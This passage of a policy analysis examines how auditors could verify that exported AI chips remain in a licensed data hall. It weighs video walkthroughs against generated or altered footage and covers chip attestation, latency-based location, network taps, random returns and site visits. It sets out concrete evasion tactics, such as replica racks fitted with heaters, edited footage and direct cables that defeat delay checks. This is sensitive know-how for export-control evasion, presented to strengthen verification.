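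Shapes can also drift while they are in view. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StrideWorld*, using 54,600 videos generated by 15 open models. They started each video from a picture in which they knew the distance to every surface, then followed selected points as the camera moved. They used half of the points to work out where the camera was and the other half to check whether the scene had kept its shape. All but one of the models deformed their scenes, with errors up to 7.3 times those in a rigid computer rendering along the same camera path.

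Reconstructing the scene from the video itself, which is the more common method, detected deformation in only three of the 15 models, because the reconstruction adapts to the errors. An auditor using this test would therefore need independent measurements of the hall, such as a laser scan made during a visit. The test would also have to work on blurred, shaky footage from a hand-held camera.

Instead of using a world model, an operator could scan its own hall while the servers are still there and render the walk with ordinary 3D graphics software, as *StrideWorld* did for its rigid comparison videos. The racks would keep their shape, and every aisle would stay consistent however long the video ran. Convincing hands, moving cables and opened servers would take more work.

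It may be easier still to film a real walk and alter only part of it. A technician could walk past empty racks while software filled them in, or past replicas while software changed their labels. The closest measurements concern faces. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 live video sessions with six people, and in 72 of them software replaced the person's face in real time. When the person sat still, a detector not trained on these face-swapping tools gave a random fake session a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one 87.8% of the time. This rose to 98.8% when the researchers averaged the detector's scores over randomly chosen actions, such as turning the head.

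Not every request helped. With one of the two tools, asking people to cover part of their face lowered the figure from 91% to 84%. This may be because that tool has a feature that keeps hands in front of the false face, but the researchers didn't test it with the feature off. An auditor who asks a technician to put a hand across a server label could have the same problem, so somebody would need to test each request against current tools before relying on it.

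False alarms would also be a problem. Firc and colleagues' full system accepted two of the 72 fake sessions but rejected four of the 36 genuine ones. At that rate, an auditor who did one walkthrough a month in each of 100 honestly run halls would wrongly suspect about 11 of them every month.

Delay can also reveal a false face. People using one took half a second to a second longer to complete each action than people without one, partly because the software needed time. Faster software would reduce this difference. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026), which tests eye movements, modelled the effect. In its model, timing exposed nearly all fakes when rendering took more than 75 milliseconds, but was no better than guessing when rendering was instantaneous, however often the test was repeated.

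In a walkthrough, variation in the technician's reaction time would mask small delays. If reaction times vary by about half a second between requests and faking the footage adds 50 milliseconds, even an auditor who knew the technician's average would need about 900 requests to detect the delay clearly. Timing is more useful when a machine responds, such as a lamp that changes the light in the hall.

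The operator could also film a different hall full of real servers, which would require no synthetic video. The auditor can make this harder by asking the technician to start on the street and walk to the chosen rack without interrupting the video.

### Requests that are still hard to fake

The table gives a rough assessment of six requests an auditor could make during a walkthrough. None of the studies above measured how well these requests work on server racks, so the last column is a judgement based on the evidence on faces and generated scenes.

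| Request | How an operator could fake the answer | Protection now |
|---|---|---|
| Hold up a code | Add the code to the picture with live editing software | Low |
| Show a randomly chosen serial number close up | Paste the right number onto the label | Low |
| Tilt the label and move a hand across it | Use software that tracks the label and keeps the hand in front | Moderate, but may change with each new tool |
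| Leave an aisle and return ten minutes later from the other end | Render the walk from a scan of the full hall | High against world models, low against a scan |
| Open a randomly chosen server and take out a part | Prepare a detailed model of the inside and animate the hands | Probably the best of the purely visual requests |
| Unplug a chosen server while the auditor watches its chips go offline | Switch off the matching chips elsewhere at the same moment | Depends on coordination more than picture quality |

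Checking text in the footage, such as serial numbers, is a doubtful defence against generated video. World models still render text poorly, and The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* repeats a report that text inside Genie 4's scenes is often wrong. But an operator could generate the rack with one program and add the serial number with another, as television stations add captions.

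The world models cannot yet meet the request to return after ten minutes. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, which Google released in August 2025. If that limit doubled every 15 months, it would reach ten minutes in 2029, but two models are far too few for a reliable forecast, and progress could be much faster. *ReWorld* can already regenerate its starting view after a 64-second trip out and back, using a fixed amount of memory. Product decisions also affect the limits. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced that users could explore a scene in the older model for three minutes instead of one.

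The auditor would gain more by changing the camera than by inventing cleverer requests. If the technician carried a sealed camera that signed its pictures, the operator would have to put a false scene in front of the lens, for example on a screen. This is harder with a moving camera than with a fixed one, because the picture on the screen must change with every movement. A motion sensor inside the camera would also help, since its readings would have to match the movement in the video. The operator could still film replicas or another hall.

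### Evidence from outside the picture

Attestation is the most direct way to expose replicas. Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key. The auditor sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the manufacturer's records show which chip the key belongs to. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming with attestation from a switched-on chip, since somebody can forge the number on a label. A valid signature shows that a device holding that key was running after the auditor sent the number, but not which building the device was in.

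A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, can limit how far away a chip could be by timing the chip's reply to a question. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version.

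A dishonest operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer. It can also use the slack in the time limit to make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose a chip's authorised site is 400 kilometres from the landmark. A direct cable would return the answer in about 4 milliseconds, but the ordinary internet takes detours, so the auditor allows 10. An operator that rents a direct cable could then answer in time from 1,000 kilometres away. More landmarks near the site would reduce the slack, but even with a good network of them, the auditor can't distinguish a hall from the building next door.

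The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. A delay check would be one way to comply. BIS already requires data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users" to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Its general record-keeping rules don't require such logs, so auditors at other data centres may lack an up-to-date inventory to compare with the footage.

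Attestation and delay-based location rely on the same key, so anyone who copies it out of the chip can pass both checks using a different device in the right place. According to the MIRI report, existing chips are probably too insecure to resist the most capable states. The report suggests putting each chip and a separate security processor together in a tamper-proof box, which might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity.

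Network taps are instead meant to check what the chips are computing. In Cankaya's design, taps calculate hashes of all the data entering and leaving a group of servers and send only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator must enter the matching data into an isolated computer system inside the facility. This system repeats the servers' computation and checks whether it was allowed. The operator fails the check if the data are missing or don't match the hashes.

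This would make replicas much less useful, because they don't serve AI models. The design would work only if every connection passed through a tap, so the auditor would still need cameras or inspections to find hidden cables. Faults in the equipment could also look like cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, and says the design needs more criticism on paper before laboratory testing.

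Random returns avoid the remote check. BIS would choose a chip by serial number and ask the company to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this "high" as well and argue that the burden would be small, citing a study in which a US computing centre with 1,056 such chips already replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults.

Recalling chips detects large losses more reliably than small ones. If 10% of the chips have gone for good, fewer than 30 recalls give a 95% chance of choosing a missing one, as with tests for replicas. If only 1% of 1,600 chips have gone, the auditor must recall about 270 for the same chance. A chip moved to a neighbouring country could escape detection, since the 48-hour deadline may be long enough to fly it back. Embassy staff would also have to test the chips they receive, because a sender could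 put the right serial number on the wrong chip.

The next table shows how far each check, including power metering and visits, depends on the operator.

| Check | What it can show | What the operator still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A device with the chip's key is running now | The chip and its network connection |
| Delay-based location | That device is within a certain distance | The chip and its network connection |
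| Grid company's power meter | The site is drawing the declared power | What draws the power inside |
| Network taps | What passed through the monitored cables | Storage of the data and access to the cables |
| Random returns | The chosen chip can arrive by the deadline | Whether to send the chip, and from where |
| Unannounced visit | What is in the hall that day | Whether to open the door |

Only the grid meter keeps working if the operator stops cooperating, and its usefulness depends on who owns the grid company. An operator's refusal to cooperate is still informative if the agreement specifies what happens next. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running the cheap location check continuously, inspecting by video occasionally, and visiting sites that are high-risk or where something looks wrong.

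### One hall, two sets of cameras

Suppose a hall contains 200 servers with eight AI chips each, and their export licence requires all 1,600 chips to stay there for a year. The auditor first visits the hall to count the chips, collect a signed response from each one and scan the layout.

In the first arrangement, the auditor then installs twelve sealed cameras that film one another and the doors, and leaves a sealed hand-held camera for walkthroughs. In the second, the operator sends files from its own security cameras every month and uses its own camera for walkthroughs. The remaining checks are the same in both.

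| Check | What it rules out with sealed auditor cameras | What it rules out with operator-owned cameras | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous footage | Old or edited recordings, and an unseen removal unless somebody deceives several cameras | Nothing on its own | A false scene in front of the lenses |
| Surprise walkthrough | Empty racks, unless the technician films another hall | Empty racks only if the operator can't fake the video | Convincing replicas |
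| Signed answers from all chips | A hall where the real chips are switched off or gone for good | The same | Chips answering from another building, or copied keys |
| Delay-based location | Chips in a distant country | The same | Chips in the same region |
| Grid meter | A hall that has largely shut down | The same | Heaters or other equipment drawing the power |
| Random returns | Loss of many chips to a distant place | The same | Small losses, or chips stored nearby |
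| Unannounced visits | Replicas, if inspectors test them | The same | Changes between visits |

These checks would not detect the operator moving 100 of the servers to an undeclared building 30 kilometres away and filling the gaps with replicas that contain electric heaters. All 1,600 chips would still give correct signed answers. The extra distance would add only about 0.3 milliseconds to the reply, which ordinary network delays could hide. The replicas would draw as much power as the servers did, and any chip that the auditor recalled would arrive at the embassy on time.

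If the operator carries 100 servers out through doors watched by sealed cameras, the auditor has signed pictures of the removal within the hour, although somebody still has to review them and ask where the servers went. To hide the removal, the operator would have to put false scenes in front of several cameras at once or find a way out that the cameras don't cover.

If the operator controls the cameras, it can send last month's footage. A walkthrough would show full racks even if some of the servers were replicas. Five servers opened at random would very probably include a replica, but the operator could alter the video or direct the technician to film a real server in another building. The auditor can therefore rely only on in-person visits.

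If the auditor makes unannounced visits at random times, averaging four a year, the move will go undiscovered for about three months on average. If the operator needs the servers elsewhere for only one month, four random visits in a year have a 29% chance of catching it. Twelve visits raise this to 65%. These figures assume that the auditor finds a replica on each visit, which is very likely if the auditor switches on five randomly chosen servers.

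A sealed landmark device inside the hall might detect the move without a visit. A chip in the same room should answer it almost immediately, so an extra 0.3 milliseconds would be large by comparison. This would work only if the time a chip takes to sign its answer varied by much less than 0.3 milliseconds, which somebody would have to measure. The operator would also have to accept the auditor's device in its hall, and an operator that insists on its own cameras may refuse.

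If an export licence only restricts where the chips are located, the auditor doesn't need to know what they compute. To verify an agreement that limits training, the auditor would need to know this, and so would also need the network taps or some equivalent.
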